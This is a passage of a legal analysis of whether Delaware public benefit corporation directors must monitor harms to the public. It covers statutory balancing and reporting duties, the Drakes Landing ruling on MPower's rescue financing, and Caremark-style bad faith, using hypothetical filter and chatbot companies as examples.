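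Horton (2020), in *Terra Incognita*, suggests what the extra information might be. He considers how judges should apply entire fairness, the strictest standard of review, when a PBC's board has a conflict of interest in a merger. In an ordinary company, the judge would check whether directors gathered information about the effect on shareholders, such as an investment bank's opinion on the price. Horton proposes that the judge of a PBC's merger should also check for information about the effect on everyone else, such as a report estimating it, in dollars if possible. The proposal concerns conflicted boards and is not existing law, but it shows that gathering such information is practical.

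All of this concerns what directors should know before they make a decision. Monitoring means gathering information when no decision is pending, and the weakest part of the second premise is the step from a duty to make informed decisions to a duty to monitor. Suppose the chatbot company's directors make an informed decision to launch the product, having studied test results and found few problems. Six months later, staff learn that the chatbot is persuading people to stop taking their medicine, and nobody puts the matter on the board's agenda. If directors need information only for decisions, these directors have done nothing wrong.

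The duty may not be so narrow, for two reasons. First, Section 365(a) covers the management of the business, which goes on between meetings. Second, a duty limited to decisions would reward a board for avoiding them, since directors who never reviewed the chatbot after launch would never need to know what it was doing. But no Delaware court has held that the balancing requirement obliges a board to collect information continuously.

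A different objection is that people often weigh things they know little about. The chatbot company's directors might reason that all chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice, that their own tests suggest it is rare, and that reading users' conversations would invade their privacy. They might therefore spend the money on training the model better rather than on tracking injuries. They would have balanced users' health against other interests without any system for tracking injuries. So the second premise is false if it means that balancing always requires such a system.

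The weaker claim, that directors must make some good-faith effort to learn about serious harm, is still defensible. It is enough for the argument because the duty of oversight is itself a duty to make an effort. A board may still decide that a particular kind of monitoring is too expensive or too intrusive. But directors may not avoid information because they fear it would oblige them to act. Doing so deliberately leaves them with no estimate of the harm to weigh against the profits.

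### The statement to stockholders

The PBC provisions contain one explicit requirement to gather information. Section 366(b) requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years about how it has promoted the named benefit and the best interests of the people it materially affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, "objective factual information" based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

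These contents support the argument more than the two-year interval suggests. Managers can write the statement, but the board must set the objectives and standards itself, and a board that has never done so cannot truthfully complete the statement. The legislature evidently expected directors to define success, have someone measure it, and see the results. That is a rudimentary reporting system covering both the people the company affects and the benefit in its charter.

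But the chatbot company could issue its statement in January, release a more dangerous version of its product in February, and have no statutory reason to report on that version for almost two years. Staff could also collect all the facts in the last few weeks before the deadline. Directors might therefore comply with Section 366 in full and still learn of an injury too late to prevent many similar ones.

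The statement can also leave out harm, since the board chooses what to measure. Directors of the chatbot company could make it their objective to offer free accounts to hospitals, adopt the number of accounts as the standard, and report truthfully that they exceeded it. A stockholder could object that the company has to assess its success in promoting its users' best interests, and cannot do so honestly while ignoring the users it has made ill. The text supports that objection, but it does not specify what the standards must measure. The omission would be harder to defend for a company whose named benefit is the "reduction of negative effects", which Section 362(b) allows, because it has to measure harm to measure its success.

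The most serious objection is that the legislature wrote only one requirement to collect and report information, and set it out in some detail. Section 366(c) lets a company's charter or bylaws go further by requiring the statement more often, making it public, or requiring an outside standard or certification. Lawyers often infer from a list like this that the legislature meant to exclude anything not on it. If stockholders who want closer scrutiny can write it into the charter, judges arguably should not impose it where they have not done so.

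The inference is weaker than it looks, because Section 366 regulates what a company tells its stockholders, not what its directors know. Federal law requires listed companies to publish their financial results every quarter, but that doesn't mean their boards may ignore the company's finances in between. Section 361 also preserves the general law of corporations for PBCs, so the legislature didn't need to repeat in Section 366 any monitoring duties that directors already had. Still, the legislature could easily have created a broader duty and did not.

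The statute's drafting history supports both sides. In *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook*, Alexander (2016) recalls chairing the committee of Delaware lawyers that recommends changes to the corporation statute when B Lab, the nonprofit behind the "B Corp" certification, first proposed the new form. The committee's reaction was "far from positive". Its members thought that regulations protected society and the environment better than corporate law could. They also feared that the form would give boards too much discretion, which managers could abuse when fighting a hostile takeover. They changed their minds after the governor and the secretary of state encouraged them to study the idea.

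Lawyers with those doubts are unlikely to have wanted a broad new liability for directors. But a duty to be informed restrains the discretion they worried about. Alexander, who helped to draft the statute, also says he changed his mind after asking whether fiduciary duties should compel directors to use child labor or impose costs on future generations whenever doing so is legal and profitable. So at least one drafter was thinking about lawful harm. But his recollections are not evidence of what legislators intended, and he could have wanted boards to be free to avoid such harm without wanting to make them look for it.

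### The Model Act's alternative

When Delaware wrote its statute, B Lab was lobbying states to adopt a more demanding text, the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, or Model Act. Many states have enacted some version of it. According to Lacovara, statutes based on the Model Act commit a company to a "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment, and allow it to add specific benefits. The Model Act requires directors to consider how the company's action or inaction affects a list of groups that includes workers, customers and the community. The mention of inaction would help a plaintiff who complains that a board did nothing.

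The Model Act also requires more reporting. A company must publish an annual report that assesses its overall social and environmental performance against a standard developed by an outside body and describes anything that hindered it in creating a public benefit. The Act provides for a benefit director, a board member independent of management. This director gives an opinion in the annual report on whether the company acted in line with its public purpose and whether its directors and officers met their duties. Some versions require only publicly traded companies to have a benefit director.

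A benefit director would make the second premise easier to defend, because someone who must give such an opinion every year needs evidence for it. At the chatbot company, a benefit director would have an obvious reason to ask whether users had been harmed. Delaware left out the position and made yearly reports, publication and outside standards optional. The drafters are very unlikely to have overlooked these features, since B Lab had brought them the Model Act.

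A defendant would argue that Delaware considered a monitoring system and rejected it. But the omission is also consistent with Delaware's usual approach of requiring a good-faith effort and letting directors design the system. *Caremark* did not prescribe a compliance committee, yet courts still expect boards to try to monitor compliance. Alexander's guide to running a PBC begins its section on procedures with setting up a committee, then covers the role of management and the board's periodic activities. The guide is an experienced lawyer's advice, not a legal requirement, but it suggests that a drafter did not expect boards to think about the public only once every two years.

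The reporting requirement is better evidence of what the legislature expected boards to know than of what they actually know, because compliance is hard to check in Delaware and the PBC provisions set no fine for failing to issue a statement. A PBC must give the statement to its stockholders, but the Code does not require it to publish the statement or file it with the state. There is also no searchable list of Delaware PBCs, so an outsider cannot reliably count the companies that owe a statement, let alone those that have issued one.

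### Three kinds of public harm

The case for monitoring also depends on which harm the board ignored. Suppose a PBC makes household water filters and its charter names "clean drinking water for rural households" as its purpose. The company earns $20 million a year and has supplied 50,000 homes.

The plastic in some of its cartridges sheds a chemical that no regulation limits, and people who drink the filtered water fall ill. This is *benefit-defeating harm*, because the product does the opposite of what the charter promises. The victims are also customers, so Section 365(a) protects their interests both through the named benefit and because the company materially affects them.

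Fumes from the factory, though within its permit limits, give nearby children asthma. The harm is unrelated to drinking water, but the company's conduct materially affects the children, so the board must weigh their interests too. Such harm can be called *stakeholder harm*, and it carries no less weight under the Code than benefit-defeating harm.

The company's delivery vans also make the towns they pass through very slightly noisier. Section 365(a) does not require the board to weigh such *remote harm*, which neither undermines the named benefit nor materially affects anyone. Anyone whom the company's conduct seriously injures is by definition materially affected, so remote harm includes only harm that is trivial or that someone else's conduct caused. The hard disputes will be about causation. If a burglar steals solvent from the factory and pours it into a river, the company's lawyers will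 argue that the burglar's conduct injured the people downstream. The victims' sympathizers will reply that leaving the solvent unlocked was the company's conduct.

Two boards might handle the cartridge problem differently. The first sends a sample to a laboratory and learns that about 3% of the cartridges shed the chemical, which would affect 1,500 homes. Replacing every cartridge would cost $4 million. The directors could replace them all, trace the faulty batch, or warn customers while engineers redesign the part. These options treat customers differently, but each could result from balancing, and a court would probably defer to the directors' choice.

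The other board never tests anything. It knows about the $20 million and the 50,000 homes but has nothing to weigh against them. In its statement to stockholders, it can truthfully report the number of filters installed, and the directors may sincerely believe that they are promoting clean water. But the charter names clean water as the purpose, and the number of filters doesn't show whether the water is clean. These directors are not yet in bad faith, since they may never have thought about the plastic. They would be much closer to it if an engineer had suggested a test and they had refused for fear of the result.

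For the fumes, the directors' duty under Section 365(a) is the same, but a breach would be harder to prove. A charter that names clean water puts every director on notice that water quality is the board's concern, but not that asthma is. Directors who never asked about the neighbors could more believably say that the question had not occurred to them, which would be carelessness rather than conscious disregard.

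The charter's wording can change which category a harm falls into. Suppose the factory draws so much groundwater that a nearby village's wells turn brackish. If the charter names clean water for the company's rural customers, this is stakeholder harm. If it names "clean water" without qualification, the company is destroying what it promised to provide. Broad wording can therefore strengthen the case for monitoring a harm that plainly falls within the stated benefit, even though it makes most other failures harder to prove.

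### Duties to people and to the purpose

Scholars disagree about what directors owe the duty to, and so about which of these harms they should look for. Lacovara argued that directors of benefit corporations have a "duty of obedience" to the company's public purpose, in addition to their duties of care and loyalty. He took the idea from nonprofit law, under which the directors of an animal charity must keep it working for animals. He wrote two years before Delaware's statute and relied on other states' laws, which described creating a public benefit as a purpose of the company, separate from its business. Some also described it as an obligation. He also thought the activities a company describes in its annual benefit statement help define the purpose its directors must obey.

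The analogy fits benefit-defeating harm best. Directors cannot obey a purpose for long without knowing whether the company is defeating it, so the filter company's board would need to find out about any harm to the water. A duty to obey the clean-water purpose would not oblige the directors to ask about the fumes, though other duties might.

Lacovara answered several objections. Some statutes state that directors owe no duty to the people who benefit from the company's purpose, but he replied that this doesn't rule out a duty to the purpose itself. He answered the worry about nuisance suits by arguing that the law could limit who may sue, and that judges could check each complaint against a single document, the charter. He answered the worry that good candidates would refuse to serve as directors by arguing that a for-profit company can pay them and buy insurance, and that it chose its legal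 form knowing the risks.

Lacovara's theory fits Delaware only in part. Section 362(a) does require a PBC to identify its benefit in its statement of purpose, as the benefit "to be promoted by the corporation". But a PBC's directors must balance its mission against investors' profits, which a charity's directors don't have to do. Lacovara also relied on the supermajority votes that companies in other states needed to change their public purpose, because this requirement made the purpose resemble a charity's. Delaware no longer requires such votes.

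Strine and McDonnell start from the interests of everyone the company affects, so the duty they describe also covers harm to stakeholders. *Committing to Doing Good and Doing Well* (McDonnell 2014) compared directors' duties in benefit corporations and ordinary ones across the main types of fiduciary case. McDonnell predicted a modest "flattening" of the risk of liability, with benefit corporation directors facing somewhat more risk where ordinary directors face little, and somewhat less where ordinary directors face the most. Oversight claims rarely succeed against ordinary directors, so his prediction implies that benefit corporation directors face a slightly higher risk from such claims. He thought the statutes had "got it just right" because they created enough risk to make managers pay attention to their duties without frightening them away.

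Strine observed that only stockholders can enforce the duty, so its practical effect depends on socially responsible funds that will vote their consciences instead of taking short-term gains. By 2021 McDonnell increasingly believed that the form cannot by itself create a credible commitment to people other than stockholders. In *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), a review of a book by Michael Dorff, McDonnell attributes to Dorff the similar view that benefit corporations do less than they might to encourage better behavior. These doubts are about how well the duty works. All these writers accept, in some form, that directors must weigh the interests of the people their company affects, and if that is right, the filter company's board needs at least to ask whether the water is safe to drink.

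## What courts have decided about public benefit corporations

Vice Chancellor Cook issued the first opinion on what a PBC's directors owe, *Drakes Landing*, on July 29, 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created the form. The case was about the terms of a rescue financing, but parts of Cook's reasoning are relevant to monitoring, and a court facing an oversight claim would have little else to start from.

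### The decisions so far

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law on PBCs before Cook's opinion. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, more cautiously called it the first *written* decision on directors' duties when control of a PBC changes hands. The word "written" matters because Court of Chancery judges sometimes rule orally, and those rulings are easy to miss.

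The only oral ruling found in a PBC case comes from the same lawsuit. In a telephone hearing on August 21, 2025, the court refused to expedite the case. Cook later cited the transcript only for the plaintiffs' concession that the directors who approved the deal were independent.

*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case about Meta, mentions the choice of legal form only in passing. According to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025), the court suggested that Meta could have chosen another form, or written different terms into its charter, if it wanted its directors to consider stockholders' wider portfolios. The center thinks this may signal that judges will defer more to PBC boards. But Meta isn't a PBC and the remark didn't affect the outcome, so it is weak evidence either way.

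None of these rulings concerns oversight. No appeal from *Drakes Landing* or later ruling on the same provisions has come to light. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a law firm's commentary from September, mentions neither. Another judge of the Court of Chancery could disagree with Cook, and the Delaware Supreme Court could overrule him.

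### MPower's rescue financing

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends money to international students to attend college in the United States. It had issued more than $600 million in loans and seemed close to profitability in late 2024. But its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on January 31, 2025, and it did not have the money. It had hired an investment bank to sell up to $100 million in stock at more than $20 a share, but the effort failed.

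Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and about 25% of its common stock. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in new financing. In return they wanted the right to convert their existing debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. MPower's previous financing round, in 2021, had valued its stock at $15.50 a share. At $2.25, $109 million of debt would convert into about 48 million shares, compared with about 7 million at the 2021 price. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85% and reduce everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%.

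Tilden Park had chosen two of the company's nine directors, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Those two did not take part in the vote on January 31, when the board approved the outline of the deal. The board then appointed a special committee of three independent directors to evaluate the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, which it told to look for a similar amount of money with much less dilution. Other investors had from March 6 to March 15 to study MPower's documents and submit offers.

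The complaint described several weaknesses in this process, and Cook had to accept its facts as true at this stage. Gordian never approached obvious candidates such as the student lenders Sallie Mae and Navient, and it turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered $20 million. The chief executive and a company lawyer both recommended a stockholder vote, and one member of the committee had said early on that any dilutive deal should need one. A Tilden Park director objected. In mid-March, holders of more than half the stock wrote to oppose the deal and ask for a vote, but the committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. Under the final agreements, the funds would lend about $28 million and could appoint seven directors. MPower would also need the funds' consent to issue stock, merge, or hire and fire managers.

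Stockholders who together owned nearly 30% of the company sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties, mainly by not searching hard enough for a better deal, and accused the funds of aiding and abetting the breach. They also asked for an injunction but dropped that request during oral argument. Cook dismissed both remaining claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot amend and refile them.

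### The duty to get the best price

Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to get stockholders the best price reasonably available. The Delaware Supreme Court set this rule in *Revlon* (1986). Nobody disputed that the rule would have applied to MPower's financing if MPower had been an ordinary corporation, since the financing stood to give the funds control.

Suppose two bidders want to buy the water filter company from the previous section. One offers $100 million and plans to stop serving rural households, while the other offers $95 million and would keep serving them. Under *Revlon*, the directors of an ordinary corporation would have to accept the $100 million offer if the offers were otherwise equal. If PBC directors had to do the same, they would have to ignore the named benefit in one of their most important decisions.

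Cook concluded that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to get the best price when they sell the company. He asked whether *Revlon* sets a standard of conduct for directors or a standard of review for judges. The Delaware Supreme Court has written both that *Revlon* creates no new kind of duty and that there is a single "*Revlon* duty" to get the best price. Cook held that *Revlon*, if read as a standard of conduct, contradicts the balancing requirement in Section 365(a). Strine had reached the same conclusion in 2014.

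Something like *Revlon* may survive as a standard of review, because selling control still tempts directors and managers to put themselves first, whatever is in the charter. Cook therefore suggested that judges might apply "PBC enhanced scrutiny" and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He also cited a proposal by Alexander and his co-authors, under which a court might check whether directors made reasonable efforts to maximize the total value of a deal, but defer to them on how to divide that value between stockholders and the public. Cook left the choice open, but added in a footnote that these plaintiffs would "almost certainly" have lost under his version.

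Enhanced scrutiny of a PBC's directors would probably not help a stockholder who complains that they failed to monitor harms. Cook quotes an earlier opinion that reserves enhanced scrutiny for situations, such as a sale of control, in which directors both face subtle temptations and intrude on stockholders' rights. A board that fails to track what a chatbot tells sick people does not intrude on any stockholder right, so a judge would have little reason to depart from the ordinary test for oversight claims, which is bad faith.

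Lawyers disagree about how much weight the *Revlon* conclusion carries. Greco and Guarnera call it a holding, as does the law firm Cooley (2026), while Morrison Foerster writes that the court did not rely on it. Morrison Foerster is technically right, because Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbor in Section 365(b), which would have protected the committee whether or not *Revlon* applied. Later judges will probably follow his reasoning anyway, because it is hard to deny that *Revlon* conflicts with the text of Section 365(a).

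Wachtell Lipton (2026) summed up the ruling by writing that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. The lawsuit tested only whether they can, because the plaintiffs complained that the committee got too little for stockholders, without anyone claiming it did too little for students. The opinion therefore confirms the first premise of the argument for a monitoring duty, that PBC directors must balance these interests, but it doesn't show what happens to directors who don't.

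### Why the directors won

Section 365(b) deems PBC directors to have satisfied their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision is informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook required the plaintiffs to allege facts showing that the committee's decision failed this test. Greco and Guarnera describe the result as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

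The plaintiffs had already conceded that the committee was disinterested. For the "sound judgment" element, Cook borrowed the test for corporate waste, which a plaintiff can meet only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower received cash it badly needed, so the plaintiffs could not meet that test. Cook also found that they had not alleged enough to show that the committee was uninformed.

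He dismissed the claim against the committee on this ground, so it is a holding. The claim against the funds failed for the same reason. An exculpation clause only shields directors from damages, so they may still have breached their duties, and someone else may have helped them. Section 365(b) deems the duties satisfied, so there was no breach for the funds to have aided. If the safe harbor covered a failure to monitor, it would likewise defeat the claim completely, not just limit what the directors had to pay.

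### Being informed about all three interests

Cook did not decide how closely a court should check whether PBC directors were informed about a sale of control. The plaintiffs would have needed to allege gross negligence under the business judgment rule, which they admitted they could not do, or unreasonable efforts by the committee to inform itself under enhanced scrutiny. Cook reasoned that because PBC directors must weigh three interests, the plaintiffs had to allege such a failure "as to the three interests". They had challenged only the search for a better deal, which concerned stockholders' money.

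Under this reasoning, what directors need before they decide includes information about the people the company affects and about its named benefit. This supports the second premise of the argument for monitoring, that balancing requires information, at least for decisions. Greco and Guarnera accordingly advise lawyers to make sure that directors inform themselves about each interest and that the minutes show they did.

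The rest of the passage could badly hurt a plaintiff's case. Glover and Korn, like Cooley, read it to mean that a complaint must allege an unreasonable failure to become informed about all three interests. Morrison Foerster points out that a director could then, it seems, defeat the claim by showing that he or she had considered any one of them. The directors of the chatbot company read the sales figures every month, so no stockholder could truthfully allege that they were uninformed about stockholders' financial interests. Under this interpretation, they would count as informed even if they knew nothing about users who had stopped taking their medicine.

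That would be a strange result, since directors can't balance three interests if they know about only one. A later court could avoid it by reading the passage more narrowly, to mean that challenging the price alone doesn't show that a PBC's directors were uninformed. Cook had no reason to consider a complaint alleging that directors were fully informed about profits but knew nothing about harm. But defendants will quote his wording, which fits the harsher reading better.

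The passage is close to a holding because Cook left open which test applies and so had to show that the complaint failed under both. But the passage matters only where a court uses enhanced scrutiny to decide whether directors were informed. A court that chose the business judgment rule would ask about gross negligence and might never reach the question.

### Failing to balance as bad faith

The safe harbor was enough to support Cook's ruling, but he also discussed two other defenses: MPower's exculpation clause and Section 144(a)(1), a separate safe harbor for transactions in which a director or officer has a conflict. Both defenses depended on whether the committee had acted in bad faith. Cook wrote that he did not need to decide that question, so his remarks on it are dicta, which later judges may find persuasive but need not follow.

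The plaintiffs argued that the committee acted in bad faith because it had not balanced anything. Cook accepted that it is "conceivable" for a plaintiff to plead bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. He took the second phrase from *Lyondell* (2009), in which the Delaware Supreme Court asked whether directors selling a company had utterly failed to attempt to get the best price.

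This remark is the opinion's strongest support for a duty to monitor public harms. Its test closely resembles the one for a claim that directors set up no oversight system, since even a poor effort avoids liability under both. Directors who refuse to learn whether their product is hurting people have arguably not tried to weigh those people's interests. But Cook doesn't draw the comparison. He never mentions *Caremark*, and he cites one of the McDonald's oversight rulings only for general points about standards of review and gross negligence.

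He also found that the plaintiffs had not alleged a failure to balance. Morrison Foerster notes that their complaint used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what type of company MPower was. They first claimed in a later brief that no balancing had occurred, which was too late. They argued that the record contained no sign of balancing, but they had never asked to inspect MPower's records, so Cook would not infer anything from the lack of evidence. Cooley observes that the defendants won because the plaintiffs had not pleaded a failure to balance, not because the evidence showed that the committee had balanced. It remains unknown whether the committee's members ever discussed the students.

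Cook allowed that a total failure to balance might be bad faith, but noted that Section 365(c) lets an exculpation clause cover a failure to balance unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Directors who never tried to balance might therefore owe no damages, even if they acted in bad faith in the ordinary sense.

Cook considered in a footnote how this would apply to MPower. If "conflict of interest" refers to the directors who made the decision, Section 365(c) "would seem" to block damages against the committee, whose members had no conflict. If it refers to the whole board, the plaintiffs had not clearly alleged a conflict, because a director does not have one merely because a lender chose them for the board. Cook did not analyze the question further because the defendants had not raised Section 365(c).

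This makes the footnote weaker authority than an ordinary side remark. Neither side had argued about what the provision means, and Cook didn't need to decide. Glover and Korn call the passage "express dicta" and list the effect of Section 365(c) on other protections among the questions left for future cases. But that helps a plaintiff only a little, because much of what Cook wrote repeats the statute. A plaintiff can still argue about what the text covers, including whether refusing to gather information amounts to a failure to balance.

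### A vote and a silence

Cook examined only one deliberate decision, the committee's approval of the financing on March 28. He could ask who made it, what they had learned beforehand and what the company received in return.

These questions are hard to answer about a board that does nothing. If the chatbot company's directors have never discussed injuries to users, there is no vote to examine and no date by which they should have been informed. The waste test doesn't fit either, since the company has not exchanged anything. Glover and Korn stress that Section 365(b) protects qualifying decisions, so the directors would first have to identify one. That would be easier if they had considered a monitoring program and rejected it as too expensive. They would then look much more like MPower's committee, and a court could ask whether they knew enough when they rejected the program.

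The parties' interests also limit what the case can show. The plaintiffs wanted more money for stockholders, so they had no reason to argue that directors owe much to anyone else. The defendants relied on the balancing requirement because it freed them from *Revlon*. Cook therefore heard balancing presented mainly as a defense. A stockholder suing over the chatbot would present it as an obligation, and could make arguments about the statute's purpose that nobody made in *Drakes Landing*.

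Cook's requirement of specific allegations would also apply to an oversight claim, and would probably be harder to satisfy there. He applied a lenient test, whether the plaintiffs could conceivably prove a claim on the facts they alleged, and they still lost. An oversight plaintiff normally has to plead particular facts to establish demand futility. Alleging that a board has never mentioned the public would not be enough without evidence of what the directors knew.

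Based on the case, Morrison Foerster advises PBC boards, as part of their oversight, to stay informed about how the company is advancing its named benefit and how its decisions affect people. A board that followed this advice would be hard to accuse of bad faith, but Cook's opinion does not require boards to follow it.

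## Whether ignoring the named benefit is like ignoring the law

Directors act in bad faith when they consciously disregard a duty they know they have. In most oversight cases, that duty comes from a law that binds the company, such as a food safety regulation, because directors must try to make sure the company obeys it. The third premise is that the chatbot company's directors act in bad faith if they deliberately avoid learning about harm to users, even though no such law binds the company. This can be true only if the company's charter or the statute it is incorporated under gives the directors a duty that they disregard by avoiding this information.

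Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark's Atom*, trace the courts' distinction between illegality and business risk to this need for a known duty. Directors may not let a company break the law, so directors who ignore lawbreaking disregard a duty. No comparable duty covers ordinary business risk, since a board may decide which lawful risks to take. On this account, Citigroup's directors had no specific duty about mortgages to disregard. PBC directors differ because the balancing requirement and the charter both identify particular interests.

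There are three arguments for treating that difference as bad faith. The first is that the balancing requirement is a law like any other, the second is that directors have a duty to obey the charter, and the third is that the named benefit is a mission-critical risk.

### The balancing requirement as a law

Section 365(a) is part of a statute, and Cook described PBC directors as "statutorily required" to balance. Directors who deliberately ignore the requirement are therefore knowingly violating a statute. Delaware does not let the directors of any corporation do that, even when it is profitable.

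One difficulty is that the laws in oversight cases govern how a company treats outsiders, while Section 365(a) governs the board. Directors need a reporting system to find out whether employees are breaking food safety rules, but not to find out whether they themselves have done the balancing that Section 365(a) requires. The argument may also erase the distinction between legal risk and business risk. Section 141(a) provides that a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. If neglecting any duty in the corporation statute counted as breaking the law, the stockholders in *Citigroup* could have said that the directors violated Section 141(a) by failing to manage the bank's mortgage risk.

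A plaintiff can avoid both problems by not calling the failure lawbreaking. In *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*, Pollman (2019) describes how the Delaware Supreme Court explained bad faith in a 2006 case over a $130 million severance package at Disney. Directors act in bad faith if they pursue a purpose other than the corporation's best interests, intend to violate positive law, or intentionally disregard their duties. They can intentionally disregard a duty without breaking any outside law. Section 365(a) undoubtedly gives directors a duty, and it is more specific than Section 141(a), which puts the board in charge without naming anyone whose interests the board must weigh.

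The more serious objection is that an instruction to balance has no clear point of violation. If a regulation limited a chemical in drinking water to five parts per billion, the filter company would break the law at six. Section 365(a) contains no such number. Shapira (2024), in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, lists the clarity of the legal obligation among the outward signs from which judges infer bad faith. Bubb and Cohen similarly object that directors asked to serve many groups at once can defend almost any decision as serving someone.

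The economic theory in Bubb and Cohen's article strengthens the objection. It uses a distinction between prices and sanctions that the legal scholar Robert Cooter drew in 1984. The state charges a price for conduct it permits, such as a tax on each ton of a pollutant, and imposes a sanction for conduct it forbids, such as a fine for running a red light. Sanctions work better when lawmakers can identify the right conduct more reliably than they can measure the harm from other conduct. A company that breaks the law whenever the expected fine is smaller than the profit therefore disregards the lawmakers' judgment about right conduct. For that reason, Bubb and Cohen would require directors to monitor compliance with laws backed by sanctions. But in Section 365(a) the legislature left directors to decide how many injuries are too many, so a judge who thought they had struck the wrong balance would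 have no legislative standard to enforce.

The legislature did decide that directors must make the judgment. Suppose a will instructs an executor to divide an estate fairly among three children. The executor has great freedom over the shares, but disobeys the will by refusing to find out whether the third child is alive. Similarly, a judge can see that directors who refused to learn anything about users' health never tried to balance it against profit, even if the judge doesn't know the right balance. Cook accepted that a total failure to try could conceivably be bad faith, although Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code (2024) may block damages.

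Leaving the trade-off to the board also makes the board's effort more important. When a regulator sets a limit on a chemical, someone has already weighed the public's health against the cost of protecting it, but nobody has done so if the legislature leaves that task to directors and they decline to do it.

A plaintiff would find it harder to prove what directors knew about the duty. PBC directors can hardly deny knowing that they must balance, but they may not know that balancing requires them to monitor harm, because no Delaware court has said so. Directors who sincerely believe that one discussion a year is enough may be wrong about the law without being in bad faith. A plaintiff would do best against directors who avoided information because it might oblige them to act, since that motive suggests they understood the duty. Even those directors could claim that they were avoiding records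 that lawyers for injured users might one day obtain, which a board has reason to do whether or not it has to balance.

The first plaintiff to bring such a claim would therefore probably lose, but the lawsuit could still create a known duty for later boards. Allen announced the modern duty of oversight while approving a settlement that brought Caremark no money. He assumed that directors would respond to a statement of their duty even without a serious threat of liability, according to *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (Arlen, 2023), which draws on interviews with him. If a court said that PBC directors must try to monitor harm, directors could not claim afterward that they were unaware of the duty.

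Legal advice can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) advises directors to stay informed about the named benefit. If a board's own lawyers repeated that advice, directors who ignored it would have trouble pleading ignorance.

### The duty to obey the charter

The duty of obedience requires directors to keep a company within the limits of the law and its charter. Early American charters set narrow limits. Pollman explains that until the middle of the nineteenth century, state legislatures created each corporation by a special act, for a specific activity. A company chartered to dig a canal had no power to open a bank, and lawyers called an act outside a company's powers *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". States later removed most of these limits by letting companies form for almost any business.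 The requirement that the business be lawful survived, and in Delaware it is in Section 101(b) of the corporation statute.

Modern courts apply the duty mainly to directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law. In 2011 Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, considered claims against the directors of Massey Energy, a coal company, after an explosion in one of its mines. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. He added that mine-safety laws exist to protect miners, not Massey or its stockholders. Under this principle, directors who break such laws for profit are disloyal to the corporation even if its stockholders gain. Delaware law therefore already treats some harm to outsiders as disloyalty, but only if the harm is illegal.

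A PBC's charter must name a specific public benefit as a purpose of the company, which restores some of what charters lost in the nineteenth century. Following Lacovara, stockholders could argue that directors must obey that purpose as they must obey the law.

A purpose clause gives a company power and direction but seldom forbids anything specific. "Clean drinking water for rural households" points the filter company toward selling filters but doesn't rule out any particular plastic. Delaware also lets a charter authorize "any lawful act or activity", so a company can adopt a public purpose without giving up its other powers. Selling a defective cartridge is a poor way to provide clean water, but it isn't beyond the company's powers the way banking was beyond a canal company's.

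Pollman bases directors' duty to obey the law on the fact that corporations exist only because the state charters them. By insisting on this duty, corporate law acknowledges society's interest in the rule of law. Stockholders can't waive it. A named benefit is a weaker limit on directors than the law is, because the company's founders chose the benefit and its stockholders can vote to remove it.

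Directors still have to follow the charter until the stockholders change it, and a PBC's purpose does forbid running the company for its stockholders alone. Bubb and Cohen distinguish the duty of care, which governs how well directors pursue a permissible objective, from the duty of obedience, which determines what objectives are permissible. An ordinary board may aim only to maximize long-term profit within the law, but a PBC's board may not. If the filter company's directors privately agree that clean water is only an advertising slogan and that they will consider nothing but returns, they have abandoned the company's purpose, even if every later decision is lawful. They have probably also committed one of the forms of bad faith described in *Disney*, pursuing a purpose other than the corporation's best interests, because the charter helps to define those interests.

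A duty to monitor requires a further argument. Bubb and Cohen justify monitoring for illegality by arguing that directors could otherwise evade the ban on knowingly breaking the law by staying ignorant. That reasoning works because employees can break the law without telling the board. But the decision to abandon a company's purpose is usually made by the directors themselves, so they don't need monitoring to learn of it.

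Ignoring the named benefit is like ignoring the law only when the company's harm defeats that benefit. The filter company can make rural water dirtier even though all its directors sincerely want it clean. Their ignorance then defeats the company's purpose as easily as ignorance defeats the ban on lawbreaking. A plaintiff suing over harm to stakeholders, such as the children's asthma, would have to rely on Section 365(a).

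### The named benefit as a mission-critical risk

The phrase "mission critical" seems especially apt for a company with a mission in its charter. In *Marchand*, food safety was so central to an ice cream company that the board's failure to discuss it suggested bad faith. Water quality looks at least as central to a company that sells filters and has promised clean water.

According to Bubb and Cohen, Vice Chancellor Laster explained in the McDonald's litigation in 2023 that a plaintiff in an oversight case has to prove bad faith but doesn't have to prove that the risk was central. Centrality still affects what a judge may infer from the board's inaction. If directors made no good-faith effort to monitor a central compliance risk, that omission can itself suggest bad faith. If the risk was minor, the plaintiff needs other evidence, such as an email in which a director asks not to be told about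 it.

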